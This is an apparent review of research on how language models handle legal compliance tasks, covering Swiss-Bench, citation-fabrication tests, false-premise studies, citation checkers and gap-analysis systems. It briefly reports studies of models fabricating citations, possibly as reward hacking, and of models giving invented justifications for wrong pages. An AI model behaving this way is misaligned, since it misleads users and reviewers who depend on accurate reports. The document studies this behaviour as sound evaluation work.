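GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 served as judges and were also among the ten models tested. The third judge, Qwen3-235B, comes from the company that made the top-ranked model. Language models tend to favour text that resembles their own, and a model's style is still visible when its name is hidden. Uenal argues that a majority vote limits the influence of any one judge. He also recalculated the ranking without Claude's votes, counting only the items on which the other two judges agreed. The order did not change, and Claude Sonnet 4 stayed fourth.

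That check addresses Claude's possible bias but keeps the other two judges that may be biased. If GPT-4o favoured itself, it gained little, since it finished eighth. If the Qwen judge favoured Qwen 3.5 Plus, that could matter more, because the model leads Gemini by less than three points. But such a preference could hardly explain why every model did badly on FINMA items.

The judges' knowledge of Swiss law is a more serious worry. They had the reference answer but not the text of the law, so when an answer cites a provision that the reference does not mention, the judge has to decide from memory whether that provision exists and fits. When tested as candidates, GPT-4o got 5.1% of the FINMA items right and Claude Sonnet 4 got 8.4%. Such judges may mistake a genuine margin number in a circular for an invented one, or accept an invented one as genuine, and the data do not show which happens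 more often. Uenal accepts that the judges' abilities limit the test on specialised questions, and recommends that Swiss lawyers check a sample of the grades.

Agreement among the judges was moderate to good. On a trial set of 30 items, the average weighted kappa was 0.605, with 0.71 between Claude and Qwen and about 0.55 for each pair that included GPT-4o. The average had been 0.512 when the judges gave an overall grade directly. Uenal credits the three-part scoring for the improvement, but the judges always used it second, on the same 30 items. Of the remaining disagreements, 91% were about whether an answer was partially correct or incorrect. The share of fully correct answers is therefore more reliable than the split between the two lower grades.

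Scores on FINMA items stay low under a less strict standard for "correct", so the models were not just narrowly missing full marks. With half a mark for each partially correct answer, Qwen's score rises from 21.9% to 29.2% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 8.4% to 12.9%. The paper's results, counted this way, match the scores by field in Helvetic AI's ranking for the second quarter of 2026, *Which AI model fits your Swiss use case?* (2026). Uenal is the founder of Helvetic AI, a Bern company that evaluates models, according to its *Frequently asked questions*.

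Helvetic AI sells evaluations that draw on Swiss-Bench, with prices starting at 8,000 francs, while the paper declares no competing interests. The company says it has no commercial ties to any model maker, so it has no obvious reason to favour one of them. But as a seller of tests, it benefits when untested models look unreliable.

### The answer key

An independent lawyer with a Swiss master's degree and experience in data protection, banking regulation and administrative law reviewed 100 of the reference answers, all for German items. The lawyer rated 73 correct and 27 partially correct, and found no legal errors. This is good evidence that the models' failures on the German items were not caused by errors in the reference answers.

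The 27 lower grades had two causes. In 13 answers, nine of them in FINMA's field, the citation named the right document and provision but no page or margin number. The other 14 did not distinguish Swiss from German law clearly enough. The lawyer rated only 55% of the FINMA answers correct. That figure seems to cover just the plain FINMA questions, of which there were about 20, since all the sampled reference answers for hallucination detection and gap analysis passed. The lawyer was strongest in data protection and federal law, and Uenal suggests that a specialist in financial regulation might have expected different citations.

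All 27 answers would have counted as correct under the formula, which gives 0.85 to an accurate, complete answer with an imprecise citation. The lawyer was stricter, and a compliance department probably would be too, since FINMA's circulars are long and readers without a margin number have to search for the passage. Some of the models' answers that passed might have failed if this lawyer had graded them by the same standard.

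But the lawyer never saw the models' answers, so the review supports only the key itself. The only evidence that the three judges applied the key correctly is the agreement among them.

### The age of the models

Uenal describes the ten models as the frontier of March 2026, but notes that cost and timing ruled out newer releases such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, dates GPT-5.4 to 5 March 2026, two weeks before the test. It also dates Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to Claude Sonnet 4, to September 2025.

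Two of the ten appear to be even older than their names suggest. Uenal reached most of the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and the paper lists the exact identifiers. The identifier for "Mistral Large 3" belongs to an update of Mistral Large 2 from 19 November 2024, according to OpenRouter's *Mistral Large 2411*. The one for "DeepSeek V3.2" belongs to the original DeepSeek V3 of 26 December 2024, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V3*, and the company's own ranking lists it under that name. Both models' training data ends in July 2024, so it could not have included any rule that FINMA issued in the 20 months before the test.

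A model's age makes a considerable difference to its general ability. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* gives that model 129 points and ranks it 171st of 260. GPT-5.4 scores about 156 on the same index. Mistral's last place in the Swiss ranking is therefore no evidence about its 2026 models. The benchmark suggests what kind of question to test on models on sale in December 2026, but it cannot be used to estimate how often they fail.

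No published rerun has tested newer models on the 395 items, though one would cost little. The company's ranking for the second quarter uses the same ten models and the same answers. An earlier ranking, Helvetic AI's *Swiss-Bench* (2026), puts the newer Claude Opus 4.6 first, but it used a previous version of the test. GPT-4o scored 89.7 points for federal law on that version, compared with 32.0% of answers correct on the later one. Results that differ this much for the same model are not comparable, so the earlier ranking cannot be used to predict how Opus 4.6 would do on the newer items. Any future rerun will also be harder because the items are public, and Uenal warns that later models may have been trained on them.

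The rankings also illustrate Uenal's warning about relying on a model's rank. The company labels the top 30% of models "Ready", so three of the ten will always get that label, even if all ten fail. Claude Sonnet 4 is one of the three, though it scored 12.9% on FINMA items. Its entry also lists the highest "compliance" score as a strength, but Helvetic AI's *The HAAS Score* explains that this score measures whether the model itself meets the EU AI Act's technical requirements, not whether it can do compliance work.

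### The follow-up and the untested remedies

*Swiss-Bench 003* (Uenal, April 2026) turned to reliability and security. It tested ten models, under their providers' default settings, on 808 items in German, French, Italian and English. The items include Swiss versions of SimpleQA, which tests short factual questions, and of a test that checks whether models repeat common falsehoods. Other items check whether a model reveals personal data or its confidential instructions. Qwen 3.5 Plus again had the highest reliability score, at 94.4%, and the lowest score was 73%.

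The much higher reliability scores in *Swiss-Bench 003* don't show that the models had learned Swiss law in the meantime, because they are self-graded, and Uenal says they are not independently validated accuracy. On the first benchmark, where other models graded the answers against a lawyer-reviewed key, the same Qwen model got 38.2%. The questions differ, so the two scores can't be compared directly, but a bank that saw only the *Swiss-Bench 003* score would be badly misled. The security scores, which were graded externally, ranged from 20% to 61%. Every model was weak at protecting personal data, with defence rates between 14% and 42%, which matters to any firm that plans to put client files into a prompt.

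Neither study gave the models the relevant rules or trained them further on Swiss law. At the end of the first paper, Uenal suggests retrieval for gap analysis and fine-tuning for hallucination detection, but says the idea needs checking on a better-balanced set of items. Uenal also writes that gap analysis is beyond current models without retrieval. The experiment shows that these ten models failed at it without retrieval, but did not test whether retrieval would be enough.

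Retrieval could plausibly improve gap analysis, because a model needs a circular's contents to compare a bank's plan with it, and models agree more closely with legal experts when researchers supply the documents. Retrieval may not be enough, however, because a model with Guidance 03/2024 in its prompt must still detect that the plan omits outside providers.

The case for fine-tuning is weaker for hallucination detection. If a draft policy attributes a 72-hour deadline to Article 24 of the Swiss data protection act, the obvious way to catch the error is to read Article 24, which retrieval supplies. Fine-tuning would have to store thousands of such articles in the model's weights, which the theory suggests is hard.

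Fine-tuning would make more sense if the models knew the rule and failed to object. Models trained to be helpful often go along with what a user has said, and training on examples of polite correction might fix that. The 8.3% average doesn't distinguish models that never learned the deadline from models that knew it but didn't correct the user. To separate the two, a researcher could first ask each model "What deadline does Article 24 set?" and then present the false claim only to the models that answered correctly. Running the same items with the article in the prompt would show how much of the failure was due to missing knowledge.

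## Tests of citations and false premises answered from memory

Uenal's benchmark could not separate the effect of a law's obscurity from that of a task's difficulty, because nearly every task covered a single field of law. To avoid this problem, Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked the same kinds of question about two laws with largely similar subject matter: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is widely discussed online, and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which is recent and has far less written about it. Three freely accessible models were asked which article governs a given matter. They answered correctly 94–100% of the time for the GDPR and about 7–40% of the time for the Saudi law.

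### The same questions about two laws

The test has 60 questions about each law. Of these, 24 ask which article governs a matter, such as sending personal data abroad. Another 18 ask whether a particular article governs a particular matter, and half of these name the wrong article. The last 18 are traps, where the right answer is that no such article exists. One trap asks which article of the Saudi law sets the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach, but that deadline is in the implementing regulations, not the law.

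Alrajeh put the questions in Arabic and English to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Super-120B between 5 and 7 July 2026. The instructions always let a model say it was unsure or that no such article existed. A program graded the answers using a key that one researcher with expertise in Gulf data protection law had checked against the official texts. Limits on free use stopped the test at 372 of the 720 planned answers. The questions were in random order, so the missing answers should not bias the results, but they make the estimates less precise, especially for Gemini.

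| Model | Answers collected | Direct questions right, GDPR | Direct questions right, Saudi law | All questions right, GDPR | All questions right, Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 164 | 100% | 13% | 89% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 153 | 94% | 7% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55 | 100% | 40% | 93% | 46% |

Gemini's 40% probably comes from about ten answers, so its lead over the other two may be due to chance. On the direct questions about the Saudi law, each model named a wrong article in 60–77% of its answers, so the models usually guessed even though they could have abstained.

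The type of question can't explain the gap, since the questions about both laws were of the same types. Language doesn't explain it either. Nemotron got 63% right in English and 58% in Arabic, while GPT-OSS got 55% in English and 64% in Arabic, so neither language was consistently better, although Alrajeh had expected worse results in Arabic. Alrajeh attributes the gap to how much text about each law the training data contained, which fits the theory that models learn exact provisions through repetition. The Saudi law is also newer and has changed since it was enacted, which may account for part of the difference.

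On questions about the Saudi law that had a right answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the correct one, and the most common error was to be off by one. Random guessing would come that close only about 14% of the time, so the models seem to have learned roughly where in the law each topic belongs. They also overused a few articles, wrongly citing Article 13 (the duty to inform people about the use of their data) 12 times and Article 7 (consent) 10 times. They did not borrow article numbers from the GDPR, even when a trap question asked about a right that only the GDPR contains, and this makes their errors harder to notice.

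Chinese models show a similar but milder weakness on Chinese law. In *CLaw* (2025), a test of how well models reproduce Chinese statutes, the best model recalled 58.8% of articles correctly and the fourth-best 24.1%. Some errors were outdated versions of the text, and others were real provisions under the wrong number.

Models that recall laws poorly also tend to write worse legal opinions. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, had 32 models recite German provisions from memory and separately write full opinions on 81 public-law exam cases. Ranking the models by how well they recalled the laws those cases depend on gave almost the same order as ranking them by the quality of their opinions (rank correlation 0.92, where 1 means an identical order). Stronger models are probably better at both tasks, so this doesn't show that knowing the text makes the opinions better.

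### Traps and false premises

Models that don't know a law also have trouble saying that a provision does not exist. In Alrajeh's test, they correctly abstained on 89% of the trap questions about the GDPR but only 50% of those about Saudi law. They did worst when a deadline was in the regulations rather than the statute, attributing it to an article of the statute in six of nine answers (67%). With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to over 90%, but the error is natural for a model whose training data often mentions the deadline and the law together. The Swiss rules on reporting cyberattacks have the same structure. Alrajeh also asked what Article 32 of the Saudi law covers, although a royal decree had repealed that article. Two of the four answers described its supposed content.

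When a question paired a real article with the wrong subject, the models accepted the false premise in 19% of 52 answers and rejected it in 63%. They confirmed only 58% of the correct pairings, so the rejections don't prove that they knew the articles, since a model that always answered "no" would reject every false premise.

The paper doesn't break these figures down by law, but one can estimate them from overall accuracy, which is an average over the three types of question. The models must have got roughly 80% of these yes-or-no questions right for the GDPR and 40% for the Saudi law. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because "unsure" counts as wrong.

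Even so, 63% is far above the Swiss benchmark's 8.3% average for hallucination detection, probably in part because models only had to answer "no" here and didn't have to supply a correction.

Some models resist false premises much better than others. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 questions with false assumptions about Islamic law. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro challenged 92% of them, while GPT-5 and Grok-4 accepted between 18% and 25%, and weaker models accepted more. Adding worked examples to the prompt made models more likely to accept a false assumption when they lacked the exact knowledge. Developers often add such examples to improve answers, so they should first test how the examples affect the model's response to false premises.

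### Confidence as a warning sign

In Alrajeh's test, a firm could not have filtered out false citations by asking the models how sure they were. Their stated confidence averaged 0.91 for fabricated citations and 0.95 for correct answers. A firm that accepted only answers with a confidence of 0.8 or more would have let through 91% of the fabrications, and raising the threshold would soon have excluded most of the correct answers too.

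Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, had already found that models gauged their own certainty about the law poorly and often accepted false premises. In the first systematic test of its kind, four models answered questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. The share of hallucinated answers ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. Developers have since replaced all four models, so these rates are of historical interest only.

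Later models made far fewer false citations when drafting documents, though progress was uneven. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of the free ChatGPT. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates are lower than Dahl's partly because a model drafting a document can choose cases it knows well. They also count as false only citations to cases that don't exist or whose name doesn't match the reference, so a real case that doesn't support the argument counts as correct.

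The best evidence on the newest models comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a general test of knowledge with 6,000 hard questions in six fields, including law. Each question has a short exact answer. Models answer without tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. This rate differs from the chance that an answer is wrong. A model that answers 90% of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a rate of 100%, although only 10% of its answers are wrong.

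The scores in the 2025 paper and in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version current in November 2026, make it possible to calculate how often each model was wrong and how often it held back:

| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
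| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

(The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding.) The newer models answered considerably more questions correctly, and the real improvement is probably larger than the scores show, since the 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. They also differ greatly in how often they guess. Leaving partial answers aside, about one in four of Fable's answers was wrong, compared with about one in 14 of Carbon's. Fable had the highest accuracy of any model tested, but Carbon would be the safer choice for unreviewed compliance work. A related model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of only 4%, so developers can evidently train a model to decline to answer when it is unsure.

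These figures pool all six fields, so they are not error rates for legal questions. In 2025 Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, but other models led in business, health and science, so the overall ranking may not hold in any one field. The original questions are all in English and come mostly from sources in English-speaking countries. It is unknown whether Carbon would abstain as readily on the Saudi law as on these questions. Alrajeh's models also abstained much more reliably on familiar law.

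### What the request can change

Someone who uses a model without sources can at least tell it not to guess. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested this on US case law. It gave 21 models legal problems from real judgments and asked for the cases the court had cited. No model scored above 7 out of 100. The scores somewhat exaggerate the failure, because a real and relevant case that the court did not cite counts as wrong, and the models had room for only about 300 words. Still, on this task and two similar ones, 20 of the 21 models named specific cases in more than 94% of the answers that had little in common with the court's list.

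Chen and colleagues then told three small models to say so if they were not certain of a citation. Llama-3.1-8B abstained in 37% of its answers, Qwen3-14B in 30%, and Mistral-7B in under 2%. The instruction removed some false citations but couldn't supply knowledge the models lacked, so the share of correct citations stayed near zero for all three.

Asking a model for citations can make it fabricate more of them. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions, a third of them on US federal case law, to open-weight models at different stages of training. Base models fabricated citations at a rate of 4.8%, compared with 56.7% for models with the further training that turns them into assistants. The rates are high partly because a third of the questions had no real source to cite. Asking for citations in the prompt sharply increased fabrication in the assistants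 but reduced it in most of the base models. The assistants also fabricated more when asked for citations than when asked only for an equally long answer, by 28 points in Naboulsi's corrected analysis and 13 in the one planned in advance.

Naboulsi suspects that training rewards answers that look well sourced, but accepts that the models may simply be following instructions. Either way, a compliance department that adds "always cite the article" as a safeguard may get more false citations if the model has no sources. The models in this experiment had 8 to 72 billion weights, probably far fewer than the largest commercial ones, so the size of the effect in current products is uncertain.

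### Checking that an article exists and that it fits

Since stated confidence was no use as a filter, Alrajeh recommends checking every cited article against the official text before the user sees it. The paper estimates that this would turn nearly all the fabrications into warnings at negligible cost, "exactly as our automatic scorer does". But the scorer had the right answer to each question, while a tool in daily use would have only the model's answer and the text of the law.

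How much such a tool catches depends on what it compares. Suppose an employee asks which article of the Saudi law governs transfers of personal data abroad. The right answer is Article 29. The table shows how a check would treat four possible answers:

| Model's answer | What the official text shows | Check that the article exists | Check of what it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 57 | The law has only 43 articles | Rejects it | Not needed |
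| Article 32 | Repealed | Rejects it only if the list records repeals | Not needed if the list does |
| Article 13 | Duties to inform people | Accepts it | Rejects it |
| Article 29 | Transfers abroad | Accepts it | Accepts it |

Most of the fabrications in the study were like the third answer, which cited a real article on another subject. A tool that checked only whether the article exists would pass them, and might do harm by marking them as verified. Alrajeh plans to publish an index of every article's subject in Arabic and English. With it, a tool could display "Article 13: information duties" beside the answer, and even an employee without legal training would probably see the mismatch.

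Checking that a cited article covers the right subject is not enough for deadlines and thresholds. If the model attributes the 72-hour deadline to the Saudi law's article on breach notification, the subject matches but the citation is still wrong, because the article contains no such deadline. Catching this error requires comparing the article's text with the specific claim. Without the regulations, the tool can warn the user but can't say where the deadline comes from.

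### Finding errors in other people's citations

Language models could do this checking themselves, and several recent tests measure how well they do it. All of them use US case law, where a citation gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page. A useful checker has to find most of the errors without raising many false alarms, and a single score can hide a failure on either count. Chen and colleagues conclude that models verify citations better than they recall them, since scores for judging whether a cited case was the right one ranged from 67 to 96. But Mistral-7B had the top score, and a model with only 1.5 billion weights scored 91, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 70. Such small models are unlikely to know more case law than larger ones. They may instead tend to give one answer that happens to suit the mix of questions.

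Liu and colleagues report misses and false alarms separately. They took 1,000 excerpts from real court briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them, including nonexistent cases, wrong names, wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They added 300 statements about cases, written by language models and mostly false. GPT-5, working from memory, found 58% of the errors, but only 37% of the passages it flagged were wrong. As an agent that could search the web and a free database of judgments, it found 84% of the errors, and 41% of its flags were right. Claude Code with Opus 4.8, using similar tools, found fewer errors (63%), but 76% of its flags were right.

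For every 100 errors in the documents, the GPT-5 agent would find 84 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20. A court clerk with time to check every flag might prefer GPT-5, but a busy compliance officer might start to ignore its warnings. Real documents usually contain a smaller share of errors than these excerpts, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

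Many false alarms came from gaps in the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that the database doesn't list. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as fabricated and GPT-5 flagged 25%, often after looking elsewhere. This problem should be smaller for a statute, because a complete official text is usually available and the number of articles is known. Circulars, guidance and repealed versions are harder to collect in full, and a checker without them could reject a correct citation to FINMA's guidance.

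In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave the models the cited text, so they only had to decide whether it supported the claim. Verma altered some real citations, either by substituting a random other case or by changing only the page. Fourteen model configurations caught 93–100% of the substituted cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

The failures resemble the 72-hour error, because a different page of the same judgment usually covers the right topic but lacks the specific point. In one example, GPT-5 accepted a citation for the proposition that courts must read statements in context. The page it was given was about competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 wrote that the page stated the point explicitly. About two thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with an invented justification like this. Such a justification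 would reassure a reviewer who read it without checking the page.

False alarms varied widely between models. Suppose a brief has 200 citations, ten of which point to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would find about eight of the ten and wrongly flag 23 good citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would find about five and wrongly flag ten good ones.

Verma then told the models to check that any quoted words appear on the page and that the page supports the exact claim. All of them found more errors and raised more false alarms, and Verma concludes that they became more sceptical without becoming more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well, as its false alarms on briefs rose from 12% to 37% of the good citations. It fits Opus 4.6 less well, because the share of wrong pages it found in briefs rose from 54% to 77%, while its false alarms rose only from 5.4% to 7.1%.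 In the brief with 200 citations, Opus would now find about eight of the ten errors and wrongly flag 13 good citations. But on court opinions it still missed nearly half of the wrong pages.

Some of this checking can be done without a language model. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page, so an ordinary text search would have caught the error. Verma left statutes and regulations for later work, but the same method should suit many regulatory claims, because deadlines and thresholds are numbers. If a policy says an article sets a 72-hour deadline, a program can search the article for "72" and its spelled-out form, and warn the user if neither appears.

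## Compliance and gap judgments compared with those of legal experts

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models the way a compliance reviewer usually works, with the rule and the firm's documents side by side. Each model read 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of AI systems and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each system was to comply with an article of the EU AI Act. The ratings agreed fairly well with those of legally trained reviewers, with kappa between 0.62 and 0.86. Three of the ten models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) also took the Swiss test, where the average score on gap analysis was 6.4%. The difference in results must therefore come mostly from the tasks, not the models.

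### Rating documents under the EU AI Act

Companies rarely publish this kind of documentation, so Marino and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write excerpts of it. The excerpts describe fictional systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam supervision, and each concerns one of five articles. The researchers told the model to build a subtle violation into two thirds of them. Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student rated the excerpts, with three raters for each, and the middle rating counted as the expert judgment.

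The prompt contained an outline of the system, the text of the one relevant article, and the excerpt. Only the reviewers could look anything up. Neither the models nor the reviewers had to work out which article applied.

In one example, a system that predicts traffic hazards was trained mostly on data from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The excerpt discloses all this, along with the provider's only partly successful corrections and a warning in the user documentation. Article 10 requires representative data. The reviewers gave ratings of 2, 3 and 3. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 3, on the grounds that the provider had documented the problem thoroughly without solving it.

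The kappa in this study squares the distance between two ratings, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. A model can therefore reach a high kappa while often being one point off. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the expert rating exactly on 60% of the excerpts and was more than one point off on only seven excerpts.

| Model | Kappa with the experts | Same rating | Higher than the experts | Lower than the experts |
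|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.83 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.73 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.72 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.70 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
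| o3 mini | 0.62 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

In compliance work, a rating that is too high can hide a gap, whereas one that is too low only adds review time. o3 mini rated 65 of the 120 excerpts higher than the experts did and only two lower. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed with the experts, its rating was too low three times out of four. Like o3 mini, GPT-4o was lenient, but it ranked the excerpts from worst to best about as well as GPT-5 did, so a firm could correct part of its leniency by setting a higher pass mark. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh worked less well, because although it reduced the average excess in its ratings from 0.46 points to 0.13, it also lowered kappa from 0.78 to 0.72.

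The experts did not agree closely. They rated one credit-scoring excerpt 1, 5 and 5, for example. Krippendorff's alpha, which extends kappa to several raters, was 0.65, and Marino and colleagues call this too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from two reviewers, one much stricter and one more lenient than the rest. Without them, alpha rises to 0.79.

The models' kappas can't be compared directly with that 0.65, because the median of three ratings varies less than any single rating. A fairer test is whether a model's ratings are closer than one reviewer's to the other two reviewers' ratings. On 60 excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test against all three reviewers, and GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed against two. The other seven models passed against none.

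Even the best of these results give little evidence of how well models spot omissions, such as the outside providers missing from the bank's incident plan. Marino and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini not to create violations out of lies or missing details, so the violations tend to be described in the excerpts themselves, as in the traffic example.

### Whether the rule affects the verdict

Marino and colleagues also removed the article's text from GPT-4o's prompt, leaving only the article's number, and kappa fell from 0.78 to 0.65. The text helped, but GPT-4o reached most of its agreement without it. The model may have learned the AI Act in training, or the flaws in the excerpts may be obvious to anyone who knows good practice.

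Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the rule in its prompt. They gave five open-weight models 3,946 cases from 20 fields, including data protection, finance and the content policies of online platforms. Each model read a rule and a description of what someone had done, and answered "compliant" or "non-compliant". The researchers then kept the case the same but deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another field, or reversed it by changing each "must" or "shall" to "must not" or "shall not". They could reverse only rules that contained those words.

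| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Verdict changed: rule deleted | Verdict changed: rule swapped | Verdict changed: rule reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

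Llama Guard, which Meta built to filter unsafe content, answered "compliant" almost every time and did no better than chance. The four general models were right about 90% of the time, and two of them did slightly better when given no rule.

A model can reach high accuracy without the rule because the answer can often be inferred from the facts. Suppose that 90 of 100 cases are like that of a clinic selling patient records without asking the patients, which almost any data protection law forbids. The other ten depend on a detail of the rule, such as whether a firm had 24 or 72 hours to report an attack. A model that never reads the rule could get the first 90 right and guess correctly on five of the other ten, for a score of 95%. If the legislature then changed the deadline, the model would still give the same verdicts.

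To test whether the models use the rule when they need it, Sadhu and colleagues selected the cases that each model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and swapping the rule changed the verdict in 73–78% of them. This is partly because of how the cases were chosen, since a swap removes the right rule and the models had already got these cases wrong without it. Reversing the rule is a better test because it keeps the subject the same and changes only what the rule requires. It changed the verdict in only 33–52% of the cases to which it applied, although each model had just 31 to 53 of these. The models may have responded more reliably to the rule's subject than to what it required.

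These models are older and smaller than current commercial ones, and the prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, which may have cut off the decisive clause. A second version of the prompt gave the models the whole rule and required them to quote the relevant clause before answering. No model improved significantly, and Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on the cases where changing the rule had not changed the verdict of Llama 3.3 70B, the study's main model.

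The effect also depends on the cases. When Llama 3.3 70B judged whether contract excerpts supported a given statement, changing the statement changed 32% of its verdicts, and it was right 79% of the time. Before relying on a tool, a firm can run the same check on its own files by deleting or altering the rule and counting how many verdicts change. The firm can do this without knowing the correct verdicts, but the check can't show whether the changed verdicts are correct.

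*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) tests a compliance agent for Quebec. The agent uses an index of 13 legal instruments, from Quebec's privacy law to the Paris Agreement, and GPT-oss 120B scored 15 short government statements from 0 to 1. It classified all 15 correctly, with almost no help from the law. The five acceptable statements scored at least 0.90 and the ten violations at most 0.05.

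But the agent scored every statement against the same summary, which the model had written from three passages retrieved with the question "what are the key points of this document?" It never searched the index for the law relevant to a particular statement. The violations were also obvious. In one, a state bans all medicine exports to another country, including essential medicines for civilians. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that a model may recognise such statements as violations without consulting any law, but they did not run the agent without the summary to check. They also did not include borderline texts, on which a reviewer would most want help.

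### Finding gaps in a bank's policies

*ComplianceNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that extracts obligations from long regulatory texts, finds the bank policy that is supposed to meet each one, and labels each pair as compliant, a partial gap or a full gap. The system covers US securities rules, the EU's investment-services rules (MiFID II) and the international standards on bank capital (Basel III). On 423 pairs from one financial institution, it reached an F1 score of 87.7.

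F1 combines precision, the share of flagged gaps that are real, with recall, the share of real gaps that the system flags. Suppose a policy manual has 100 clauses and ten of them have gaps. A system flags 12 clauses, eight of them correctly. Precision is 8/12, or 67%, and recall is 8/10, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73, or 73 on a scale of 100.

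F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so a system can't score well by flagging everything. If 10 of 100 clauses should be flagged and a system flags all 100, its recall is 100% and its precision is 10%, but its F1 is only 18%.

The score of 87.7 overstates how well the system finds gaps, because it also counts the 210 compliant pairs. The results for each label imply that this score is the share of pairs the system labelled correctly, about 371 of 423. Labelling every pair "compliant" would score about 50 by the same measure. For full gaps alone, F1 was 81.5 and recall 79.8%. The system did not label 17 of the 85 full gaps as full, though it may have labelled some of them as partial.

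GPT-4o scored 81.4 on the same pairs without retrieval and 84.2 with it. Guo and colleagues then added their own components to GPT-4o with retrieval, one at a time:

| Addition | What it does | Gain in gap F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Map of provisions | Ranks a passage higher if cross-references connect it to the obligation | 2.2 |
| Joint training | Trains one small model to find entities, obligations and cross-references together | 0.7 |
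| Source checker | Tests whether the sources support the system's justification | 0.6 |

The source checker hardly changes the labels, but it raises the share of output that the sources support from 86.7% to 94.2%, which should help a reviewer.

The exact gains are uncertain. Guo and colleagues repeated the exercise starting from a small Llama model, and both series end with identical scores on all five reported measures. Two different models are unlikely to match so exactly, so the last row probably describes the finished system in both cases. Removing the map from the finished system lowered its score by 4.6 points, twice what the map added to GPT-4o. Still, the map matters most in all three comparisons. Further training was no substitute for it. When Guo and colleagues retrained all 70 billion weights of a larger Llama model on regulatory text, its gap score fell from 86.3 to 81.7, mostly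 because it got worse at combining several provisions.

All these scores depend on someone having already listed the obligations correctly. When the system had to extract them itself from 150 documents, F1 fell to 83.4. Guo and colleagues estimate this at about two missed obligations per 100 pages. Of the gaps it missed, 35% involved duties that the rules only imply, and 29% required following at least three cross-references. On 87 pairs from a second bank, the system scored 84.1 without any adjustment.

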